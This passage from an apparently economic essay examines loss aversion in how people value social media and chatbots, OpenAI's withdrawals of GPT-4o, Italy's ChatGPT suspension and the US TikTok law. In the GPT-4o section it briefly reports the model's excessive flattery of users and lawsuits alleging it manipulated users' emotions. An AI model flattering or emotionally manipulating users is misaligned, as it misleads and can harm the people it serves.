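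For social media, the two prices are very far apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked some Facebook users how much they would pay to use the site and others how much they would demand to stop. In this pilot, which Sunstein (2018), in *How Much Would You Pay to Use Facebook?*, describes, the median user would pay $1 a month but wanted $59 to quit. Nearly half would pay nothing at all. A national survey followed, and *Valuing Facebook* (2019) calls the gap it found a "superendowment effect". Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, gives the medians for current users of nine platforms, including these:

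| Platform | Would pay per month | Would demand per month to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $5 | $99 |
| YouTube | $5 | $88 |
| LinkedIn | $8 | $99 |
| WhatsApp | $10 | $100 |

Ordinary loss aversion cannot explain a ratio of 20 to 1. With a λ of 1.955, someone who would pay $5 for a service should accept about $10 to give it up. Sunstein suggests that many people were protesting against paying for something they had always had for free. Others may use social media out of habit but consider it a waste of time and not worth paying for. People also think about what else they could buy when asked how much they would pay, but may not when asked how much they would accept.

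The selling prices also look suspicious. The medians for all nine platforms lie between $88 and $100, but people are unlikely to value LinkedIn and WhatsApp almost equally. Many respondents may have picked a large round number to show they disliked the question. A yes-or-no offer leaves less room for this, which may partly explain why the median for chatbots is so much lower than Facebook's. These surveys therefore don't show that people value Facebook nine times as much as AI. Some of the 12 percent who refused $500 may also have been protesting, in which case the committed minority is smaller than it appears.

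### Habit or better products?

The median valuation of chatbots rose from $0.52 to $11.48 in about 15 months. This could be because people got used to having them or because chatbots got better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the second explanation, calling the increase unsurprising given how much the models improved.

There is good evidence that chatbots are useful and not just habit-forming. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studied the web browsing of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The researchers used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict how much that household stood to gain from a chatbot. Simply comparing adopters with everyone else would have been misleading, because people who find ChatGPT useful are more likely to adopt it. Adoption led households to spend more time on leisure sites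 and the same amount of time on productive tasks such as studying and job hunting. Because households used ChatGPT mostly during productive tasks, the researchers infer that they got more done in the same time. The preferred estimate is that these tasks became 76 to 176 percent more efficient. The data cover only time spent, not work finished, so this estimate depends on a model of how people divide their time.

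Habit could still explain part of the increase. Regular users have the highest valuations, as they would if habit were the cause, but people also use a tool more often when they find it more useful. Habit alone should make valuations climb quickly in a person's first months of use and then level off, and many users in March 2026 were well past that stage. A continued increase among long-standing users would suggest that models had improved or that people had found new uses for them. However, each survey had different respondents, so the results can't show how individual users' valuations changed. The slight fall after March could therefore also have two explanations: established users may have come to value AI a little less, or newcomers with low valuations may have pulled down the average.

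A better test would compare people's selling prices with how much money people without access would turn down to get it, as the mug experiment did with its Sellers and Choosers. Both amounts should rise if chatbots are improving, but only the selling price should rise if people are just getting used to them.

The estimated cost of a cap on AI models depends on why valuations rose. Suppose a government had frozen models at their July 2025 level. If the whole increase in valuations came from better models, the average user would have been missing out on about $26.50 a month by March 2026, though the median valuation rose by only about $8. If part of the increase came from habit, users would have lost less, because they would have grown just as used to the older models. Both figures are also based on selling prices, and people usually put a lower value on something they have never had. But the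 figures leave out benefits beyond people's own use of chatbots, such as a drug that a better model might have helped to discover.

### People who did give up Facebook or AI

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited 2,743 users through Facebook ads and asked how much money each would need to do this. The median answer was $100. The researchers then randomly assigned half of the 61 percent who would accept less than $102 to deactivate their accounts, and the other half to carry on as usual.

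People who quit Facebook for the experiment spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They were slightly happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. Sunstein reports that the improvement was 25 to 40 percent of what people typically gain from therapy. Afterwards they used Facebook much less than the control group did.

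Participants had asked for about $100 to quit Facebook for a month, though quitting turned out to be mildly good for them. Projection bias would lead us to expect this, because people who use Facebook every day find it hard to imagine being content without it. But experience corrected the mistake only a little. When the researchers offered to pay for another month, the median person who had quit still asked for about $86. Participants may have stuck close to their first figure. They may also value things that don't make them happier, such as following politics or keeping up with friends. So even a ban that improved people's lives might not win many of them over within a month.

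Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with AI, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half were asked to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. In the 14-day group, 81 percent of those who finished the study went the whole time without AI.

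Over the two weeks, the 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the control group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw other people more often. Some participants asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. The group's working hours and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks later, the group reported using AI less than the control group did, although the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

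For most of these users, then, two weeks without AI did little measurable harm. But the researchers accepted only people who were willing to stop for $40 a week. Although that is far more than the median user wants, it excludes anyone who would refuse $500 a month. The experiment also recorded hours worked but not output, where the loss of a labour-saving tool would be most likely to show up. Participants knew they would have AI back in two weeks, so they could postpone some tasks and did not have to adjust to a permanent loss.

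### When everyone has to quit

Paying one person to leave a social network is different from closing the network. Someone who quits TikTok alone misses the jokes and videos that friends are talking about, but if everyone quits, there is much less to miss. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this difference in experiments with American college students in 2023 (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

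The researchers first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much users would need if the other participating students at the same university were also being paid to quit. Finally, they asked students to choose between keeping things as they were and deactivating all of these accounts, including their own, and measured how much money each would accept or give up to get the result they preferred.

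| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay to have everyone quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay to have everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. Bursztyn and colleagues explain this by dividing a user's selling price into two parts:

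price for quitting alone = value of the product existing + cost of being left out

For TikTok, this is $55 = −$24 + $79, and for Instagram it is $47 = −$6 + $53. In both cases, the cost of being left out exceeds the selling price. The researchers call this a product market trap, because each person has a reason to stay as long as the others do, even if most of them wish the product did not exist. Asked why they still used a platform they would rather live without, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out. Companies can make that fear worse, and staying away harder, through features that Brookings (2026) describes as widening the divide between people with and without an account.

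A national ban, such as the one Congress threatened TikTok with in 2024, is closer to everyone quitting than to one person quitting. Adding up what each person would have to be paid to quit alone would therefore overstate what users lose from a ban, and for a product like TikTok might even make an average gain look like a loss.

These numbers have limitations. About half of the users who started the surveys were unwilling to take part in a deactivation, and they probably like the platforms more than those who agreed. Even so, 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The collective deactivation never happened, because it required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up. Participants in the Instagram experiment had put the chance of reaching that number at about 45 percent, so most of them could not be sure their answers would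 have consequences.

### Are chatbots more like TikTok or like maps?

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps to check whether a general dislike of phones or technology companies could explain the results for TikTok and Instagram. A person without a map app gets lost whether or not other people have one, so quitting alone should be little worse than quitting with everyone else. Students did value the apps less when everyone would lose them, but they still wanted a substantial payment. This suggests that a general dislike does not explain the TikTok and Instagram results, since such a dislike should have applied to map apps too.

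Most uses of chatbots are like using a map, in that the benefit to one person doesn't depend on whether others have the product. In a March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 83 percent of respondents used AI to look for information, and just over half used it for practical guidance or for writing. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a leaking tap benefits just as much if the neighbours don't have chatbots. For uses like this, people would lose about as much from a ban as their individual selling prices suggest.

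Other uses are competitive. Suppose a chatbot saves a job applicant effort worth $10 a month, and going without one would lose her another $20 a month in missed opportunities because rivals send more polished applications. She would demand $30 to give it up alone, but a ban on everyone would cost her only $10. Students competing for grades and freelancers bidding for work may be in a similar position. A ban reduces the loss in this way only if it covers all the relevant rivals. A programmer with the same amounts at stake would still lose the full $30 if her rivals were abroad and only her own country banned chatbots.

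People who quit alone may also find that the alternatives to AI have gotten worse. Blank and colleagues cite several studies showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell after ChatGPT appeared. A programmer who gives up AI today has fewer people there to ask. If everyone gave it up, some of the people who left the site would presumably come back, though this could take longer than a month.

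Competitive pressure may also affect opinions about a cap. Bursztyn and colleagues mention survey evidence that a large share of consumers would like companies to release new versions of some products less often. People may buy the latest phone partly because an old one looks shabby once others have upgraded. A worker who pays for each new AI model mainly to keep up with colleagues could also prefer fewer releases, and would lose little if a cap stopped everyone from upgrading. But the survey questions were hypothetical and did not concern AI. A worker who needs a better model to finish a difficult job would still lose something under a cap, whatever colleagues were using.

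## OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

Surveys about giving up chatbots usually ask people to imagine the loss, but users of GPT-4o experienced it. The model had been the standard one in OpenAI's ChatGPT for more than a year when OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025. Users protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026 and did not reverse the decision when users protested a second time.

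### The two withdrawals

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Old conversations reopened in GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) points out that users had no transition period. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time.

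Complaints filled a question-and-answer session OpenAI held on Reddit. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced there that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying customers had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. People on the free plan never got it back. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman admitting that OpenAI had underestimated how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

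On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered more personality and let users adjust their warmth, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. It conceded that the loss would frustrate some people. According to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, company officials also said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm, a reason OpenAI left out of the announcement.

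The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted the model. Only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to pick it from a sub-menu for each new chat. If one user in twenty was a paying customer, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. To Vima notes that even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

### What became of the protest

Users had been organising under the hashtag #keep4o since August. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people tried to build their own versions of the model before the deadline. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

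*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), follows the campaign to save GPT-4o up to October 2026. By then, a petition to keep the model in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures. Another, which asked OpenAI to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others could run it, had 472. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group also asked OpenAI to release the weights, or at least to promise not to delete the model. OpenAI had not responded. Software developers will lose access too on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

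Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, stayed high for a while and then gradually declined. Hedonic adaptation would produce a decline like this, but so would people giving up hope or leaving ChatGPT for something else.

### Work, companionship and the lack of a choice

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, written by 381 accounts on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten categories it fitted, such as using the model to get more done or treating it as a companion.

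About 13 percent of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal a huge blow. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 6 percent did both. Some users had given their chatbot a name and believed it could not survive a change of model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Almost 60 percent of the posts fit none of the ten categories.

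Lai also studied how users reacted to having no choice, using a program to search the posts for words about losing a choice and words about rights, consent and fair treatment. Of the 31 posts with strong terms such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent also mentioned rights, compared with 15 percent of the others. Grief was no more common in the 31 posts than in the others. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest, and relates this to reactance, the urge to resist when someone restricts one's freedom.

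This is weak evidence of causation. The 52 percent is 16 posts, and complaining about being forced is already close to complaining about one's rights. A few accounts also wrote much of the material. The ten most active produced 28 percent of all the posts, and one account wrote 79.

Wu's larger collection suggests that the protest was about more than the model. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 percent called for access to GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini, a language model, classified the posts, and Wu has not yet checked how reliably it identified demands.

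### Does attachment close a window for safety changes?

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English. More than 90 percent came from X, and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito and GPT-5, the model users were complaining about, separately sorted the posts into six categories, and Naito settled the 27 cases where they disagreed. Posts counted as showing attachment if they described GPT-4o as something like a partner or friend, or responded emotionally to losing its personality. 78 percent of the Japanese posts showed attachment, compared with 38 percent of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company.

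Naito argues that attachment narrows the "governance window", the period in which a company or regulator can still change how a model behaves. Once enough people see a model as a companion, even a safety fix will feel to them like having a friend taken away. Companies may then keep a risky model in service longer than they should. Naito recommends measuring attachment early, introducing changes gradually and briefly offering the old and new models together.

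The posts show that some people were upset, but 48 hours of complaints cannot show how long user attachment constrains a company. Later events support a weaker claim, that attachment delayed OpenAI but did not stop it. The August protest kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for another 190 days. During that time, as 量子位 recounts, seven lawsuits filed together in November accused the model of manipulating users' emotions in long conversations. OpenAI still made safety changes in this period. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. Users started a new petition, but OpenAI kept the switching, and five months later it withdrew the model altogether.

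Both Lai and Naito studied people who chose to post about GPT-4o, and Lai's sample came from a hashtag that called for keeping it. People who liked GPT-5 or never noticed the change had little reason to post. The 27 percent in Lai's study and the 78 percent in Naito's therefore describe posts, and provide almost no evidence of how many ChatGPT users felt attached. The gap between Japanese and English posts may also reflect what speakers of each language like to share on X.

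### Was it loss aversion?

The August protest looks at first like a clear case of loss aversion, because people were angry that OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a better model. GPT-5 scored 94.6 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*.

Suppose a user considers GPT-5 10 points better at reasoning and 6 points worse as company. Without loss aversion, the switch is a gain of 4. With a λ of 1.955, the 6-point loss counts as 11.7 and the switch feels like a loss of 1.7, so the user wants GPT-4o back despite agreeing that GPT-5 is better overall. But a user who considers GPT-5 12 points worse as company would want GPT-4o back even without loss aversion, so we can't tell from an angry post alone whether loss aversion is the cause.

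Blind tests help tell these two users apart, since people can't favor a familiar model if they don't know which one it is. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, ran and paid for such a test. In 850 conversations about personal matters, such as venting or asking for life advice, 490 paid evaluators saw unlabeled answers from both models. Surge AI reports that they preferred GPT-4o in 48 percent of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43 percent, with the rest tied. That gap could be due to chance. An anonymous developer's website offered a similar test on a wider range of tasks, and a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. However, both models had to give short, plain answers in that test, which would have hidden some of the style that GPT-4o's admirers liked.

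Users seem to have been almost evenly divided between GPT-4o and GPT-5 for conversation, and many protesters may simply have lost the product they preferred. That split is also enough to explain why the protest was one-sided, because people who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to protest.

Users can prefer a model without being better off with it. Surge AI's evaluators found excessive flattery in 9 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 2 percent of GPT-5's. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company reversed it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest is better understood as grief over a broken attachment than as a reasoned judgement that the new model was less capable. But users who grieve for a model can also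 be right that its replacement suits them less.

A better test would ask people who had used GPT-4o for months which model they preferred, first without labels and then with them. If many picked GPT-5 blind and then asked for GPT-4o by name, the likely explanation would be loss aversion or some other attachment to the familiar. Neither blind test did this, so the case is compatible with loss aversion but cannot be used to measure it.

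The evidence of inertia is stronger. Before GPT-5, 7 percent of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1 percent of free users used one of ChatGPT's more powerful reasoning models on a given day, according to figures from Altman quoted in Willison (2025). Most people used the default model, so they stayed on GPT-4o until OpenAI made GPT-5 the default, and then used GPT-5.

### Why the second attempt succeeded

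| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Who lost the model | Everyone who used it in ChatGPT, where it was the default | Paying customers who still selected it, about 0.1% of users each day |
| Replacement | GPT-5, released the same day | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and tone |
| Exceptions | Developers | Developers, and some business and education customers until 3 April |
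| Result | Returned to paying customers within days | Not returned |

So much changed between the two attempts that nobody can say for certain which difference mattered most. Advance notice alone did not calm people, since they posted more in February than in August, though that may partly be because the movement was already organised and had a well-known hashtag. The number of people affected seems the more likely explanation for the different outcomes. In August, OpenAI risked annoying a large share of its paying customers at once. By February, it could have lost every subscriber who still used GPT-4o daily with little effect on its business.

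The six months in between probably helped too. Subscribers could try the newer models while keeping the old one, so most of them switched without losing anything at any point. OpenAI has since given longer notice for models with few users. Its *Model release notes* set notice periods of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, a reasoning model.

A government could withdraw an ageing model in the same way. It could require companies to stop offering the model as the default, wait for most users to leave, and then order its removal. A few people would still mind very much, just as a minority of chatbot users would refuse $500 to go without AI for a month, but they would be too few to threaten most politicians. This approach would be less useful against a dangerous new model that millions of people had just adopted. Withdrawing that model quickly would be more like OpenAI's abrupt withdrawal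 of GPT-4o in August 2025. The new model's users might also have to go back to something less capable, whereas GPT-4o's users lost a favourite model but kept a chatbot that was better at most tasks.

The protesters are also unlikely to oppose a cap. They lost GPT-4o because a newer model arrived, and they wanted the old one back. The same thing happened in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would replace GPT-5.6 with GPT-6.2. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the older model thought its replacement was worse. A cap would remove the usual reason for retiring a model that people like, although a company could still retire one to save money.

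## Government bans on ChatGPT in Italy and TikTok in the United States

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back as soon as customers complained, because the company itself had chosen to withdraw it. When a government takes a service away, users have to persuade officials or politicians to restore it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT out of the country for four weeks. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, but Americans lost the app for less than a day.

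### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after finding a fault that exposed some users' chat histories and personal information to others. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, issued an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT has to process a question to answer it, so OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

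The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, also lists ChatGPT's false statements about people and its lack of an age check, although OpenAI's minimum age was 13. In April the authority gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet its conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI added an age check and let people object to the use of their data in training, and ChatGPT came back on 28 April.

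Users had no warning of the ban, and most had known ChatGPT for no more than four months. Within days, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini objected that young people and companies used it for work, and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe without it.

### What programmers lost

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare more than 8,000 users in Italy and nearby countries. Italian users' releases of finished software fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban, then returned to normal. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and three broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

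A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study of more than 36,000 users. It compared four working days before the ban with four after it began and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users became about two percentage points more likely to produce anything on a given day, from a base of roughly 23 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been wasting time on wrong answers they could not recognise, but acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

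*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian programmers' output was 6.4 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, equivalent to each programmer losing about a third of a working day per week. It returned to normal once ChatGPT was back. Among the newest quarter of users, output fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

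The later two studies disagree about whether the ban helped or hurt beginners, and their slightly different definitions of a beginner probably can't explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues' study is the better guide to a month without ChatGPT because it covers a longer period, but its weekly estimates are erratic. Italian output was down by 8 percent in the first week, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and 7 percent in the fourth. If programmers had steadily got used to working without ChatGPT, the gap should have kept shrinking.

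Some people also avoided the loss. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in searches for ways around the block, and some users turned to other chatbots. The 6.4 percent average fall in output therefore understates how useful ChatGPT was to the programmers who lost it. If half of Italian programmers used ChatGPT before the ban and a third of those users kept access, the whole fall would have come from the third of all programmers who lost it, and their output would have dropped by about 19 percent. The average is still a fair estimate of the ban's effect on the output of Italian programmers as a group. If every large country banned every chatbot, people would have fewer ways to avoid the loss, and the average loss would be larger.

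### Investors and the public

Investors seem to have feared that the disruption would last more than a month. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined Italian firms in industries where chatbots can do more of the work, such as information and professional services. During the ban, their shares did about 9 percent worse than those of less exposed firms, after adjusting for how similar companies did elsewhere in Europe. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

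Losing ChatGPT for a month cannot justify a 9 percent fall in the exposed firms' share prices. A firm worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6 percent of its value if it lost an entire month's profit. The shares also did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban made investors worry about future regulation. If so, investors had already counted on future gains from AI, and a cap would feel to them like a loss. However, the 9 percent figure comes from a working paper. The abstract of the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), reports that Italian financial analysts issued fewer and less accurate forecasts, but does not mention a fall in share prices.

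The evidence on public opinion is thinner. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024) collected 15,005 Italian posts on X that mentioned ChatGPT and a related term such as "privacy" or "block" for their paper *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*. The share with a negative tone rose from 34 percent in the week before the ban to 61 percent during it, then fell to 36 percent in the week after. A program classified the tone, and some of the negative posts may have criticized OpenAI rather than the authority. About 71 percent of the posts date from the first eleven days of the ban. Posting might have dropped after that because users were getting used to the loss, but interest in most news stories fades about as quickly.

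The researchers also read a sample of the posts and found 152 that took a side on the ban, 100 of them against it. Only 12 of these complained about damage to businesses and new products. More called the ban authoritarian (25), said it held back innovation or left Italy behind other countries (22), or thought it pointless because other companies already had everyone's data (22). Many critics were therefore judging the ban by what people elsewhere could still do, a comparison that an international ban would remove.

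### The TikTok law

TikTok, a short-video app, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. American officials feared that China's government could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) recounts that Donald Trump first ordered ByteDance to sell its US business in 2020, but no sale followed. In April 2024, President Joe Biden signed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell. After that date, companies that distributed or hosted the app would risk fines of up to $5,000 per user. The president could extend the deadline once, by 90 days, if a sale was under way.

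The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The Court accepted that China's potential access to data on 170 million American users justified limiting speech in this way. TikTok shut down in the United States late the next evening. It returned around midday on 19 January, after Trump, who was to take office the following day, promised to delay the law. He postponed enforcement on his first day, then again in April, June and September, well beyond the single extension the law allowed.

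Another order in September paused enforcement for 120 more days, until 23 January 2026, to allow time for a sale, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*. The sale closed one day before the pause was due to end, a year late, and users kept the app. *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (Schulze, 2026) reports that the technology company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX took 15 percent each, while ByteDance kept 19.9 percent.

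### Politicians who changed their minds

Members of Congress who backed the law in early 2024 risked little in the short term, since any closure was many months away and would come after a presidential election. That March, TikTok showed many users a message urging them to call Congress to oppose the bill, and calls flooded congressional offices. A House committee still approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day.

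Some supporters of the law hesitated as the deadline approached. Three days before it, Chuck Schumer, who led the Democrats when the Senate passed the law, asked for more time, saying a closure would disrupt millions of lives. Biden, whose term ended the day after the deadline, left enforcement to Trump. Other supporters held firm, including the Republican senator Tom Cotton, who argued there was no legal basis for an extension.

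Schumer and Biden acted much as politicians would if they expected voters to punish whoever took something away from them. Schumer still wanted ByteDance to sell, so he changed his mind about the timing more than the aim. Trump's reversal is harder to explain this way, because he came out against a ban in March 2024, ten months before anyone could lose the app. He argued that a ban would help Facebook, which he called an enemy of the people, and he later campaigned as the candidate who would save TikTok. He had also recently met Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor whose firm owned a large stake in ByteDance, though Trump said they had not discussed TikTok. Party rivalry, hope of winning young voters and donors' interests could all have led him to change sides without any loss aversion among the public.

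### Support fell before the ban came near

Pew Research Center asked Americans four times whether they would support or oppose a government ban on TikTok. It conducted the first survey, reported in *By more than two-to-one, Americans support U.S. government banning TikTok* (2023), while the Biden administration was pressing ByteDance to sell. *Support for a U.S. TikTok ban continues to decline* (McClain and Dawson, 2024) covers the summer after the law passed, and *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (Pew Research Center, 2025) covers the weeks after the brief shutdown.

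| | March 2023 | July–August 2024 | February–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults: support a ban | 50% | 32% | 34% |
| All adults: oppose a ban | 22% | 28% | 32% |
| All adults: not sure | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| Non-users: support | 60% | 42% | 45% |
| TikTok users: support | 19% | 10% | 12% |
| Republicans: support | 60% | 42% | 39% |
| Democrats: support | 43% | 24% | 30% |

Most of the fall in support for a TikTok ban came early rather than as the deadline approached, which suggests that the prospect of losing the app was not what turned people against the ban. Support had dropped to 38 percent by autumn 2023, when the effort to pass a law had stalled, according to Pew Research Center's *A declining share of adults, and few teens* (2023). It barely changed between summer 2024 and early 2025, although TikTok had by then been offline for a night and faced another deadline in April. Opposition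 rose by 4 points in those months, as some undecided people made up their minds. However, few people had expected to lose the app, with only 31 percent in summer 2024 saying a ban was likely.

Most of the people who changed their minds also had no TikTok account to lose. If u is the share of adults who use TikTok, then:

overall support = u · (users' support) + (1 − u) · (non-users' support)

For March 2023 this gives 50 = 19u + 60(1 − u), so u is about 24 percent. The same calculation for summer 2024 gives about 31 percent. Of the 18 points of support lost between the two surveys, about 14 come from falling support among non-users, about 2 from falling support among users, and the remaining 2 from growth in the number of users, who are much less likely to want a ban. That growth continued, and Pew Research Center's *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) reports that 37 percent of adults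 used TikTok in 2025, up from 21 percent in 2021. A government that waits to restrict a spreading technology can expect more opponents each year, even if nobody changes their mind.

According to CBS News, 56 percent of TikTok users already opposed a ban in March 2023, compared with 11 percent of non-users. Users' opposition had risen only to 61 percent by summer 2024. The gap between the groups could reflect loss aversion or simply enjoyment of the app. Age could also contribute, because users are younger, and younger people who don't use TikTok are less supportive of a ban than older ones. The low support for a ban among users is more surprising, because most student users in experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues would have paid for everyone to quit TikTok at once. People may want a break that everyone takes together but still object to a government closing the app permanently.

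### Other reasons for the fall

Part of the fall may come from how Pew ran the first survey, which was mainly about foreign policy. Respondents had to identify the country where TikTok's parent company is based, then answer 14 questions about American foreign policy before the one about a ban. This probably made them think of TikTok more as a Chinese company than as a place to watch videos, so true support in March 2023 may have been below 50 percent.

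Doubts about the security case probably also reduced support for a ban. The share of adults who saw TikTok as a threat to national security fell from 59 percent in May 2023 to 49 percent in early 2025. Among those who opposed a ban, 61 percent cited a lack of evidence of a threat as a major reason. Officials had shared much of their case with Congress in secret, and politicians who warned about the app also campaigned on it. Biden's campaign opened an account two months before he signed the law. Reluctance to lose TikTok may have led some users to decide it was safe, but this cannot explain why non-users also turned against a ban.

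Free speech was the most common objection, and about three-quarters of both the users and the non-users who opposed a ban called it a major reason. TikTok's information and entertainment were a major reason for 76 percent of the users who opposed a ban, compared with 37 percent of the non-users. So personal loss probably explains some of the opposition among users, but most opponents who didn't use TikTok, and so had nothing to lose, objected on principle.

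Party loyalty best fits the most recent changes. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, support for a ban rose by 6 points among Democrats and fell by 3 among Republicans, as Donald Trump, a Republican president, began protecting TikTok. Loss aversion should have pushed both parties in the same direction. But Republican support had already fallen from 60 to 50 percent by autumn 2023, before Trump reversed his position, so party loyalty cannot explain the whole decline either.

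### Sudden orders and distant deadlines

Italians went four weeks without ChatGPT, which many of them used for work, and the suspension held until OpenAI met the authority's conditions. Americans lost TikTok, an entertainment app, for a night, and the government then put off enforcing the law for a year. The way each government acted might explain this difference, since the size of the loss cannot. The Italian authority is independent, so it could act at once without worrying about re-election. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) quotes Bertomeu's complaint that the authority acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials". The American law gave TikTok and its investors nine months to resist, and left enforcement to a president who had promised to save the app.

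The Italian suspension was probably easier to sustain because everyone could see how it might end. OpenAI needed only a few weeks to add an age check and an objection form. A government could also suspend a frontier model until its developer fixed a known fault. But if nobody knew how to make the model safe, the suspension would have no clear end, and users would have more reason to fight it.

The American case also included something close to a cap, mostly by accident. When TikTok came back on 19 January, Apple and Google kept it out of their US app stores until 13 February because they feared the fines. For almost four weeks, people who already had the app could keep using it, but new users could not download it. This seems to have caused much less outcry than the shutdown, as one would expect if people mind a forgone gain less than a loss. However, few people can have wanted to join TikTok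 for the first time in those weeks, and they had good reason to think that they would soon be able to.

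## What polls about slowing AI measure

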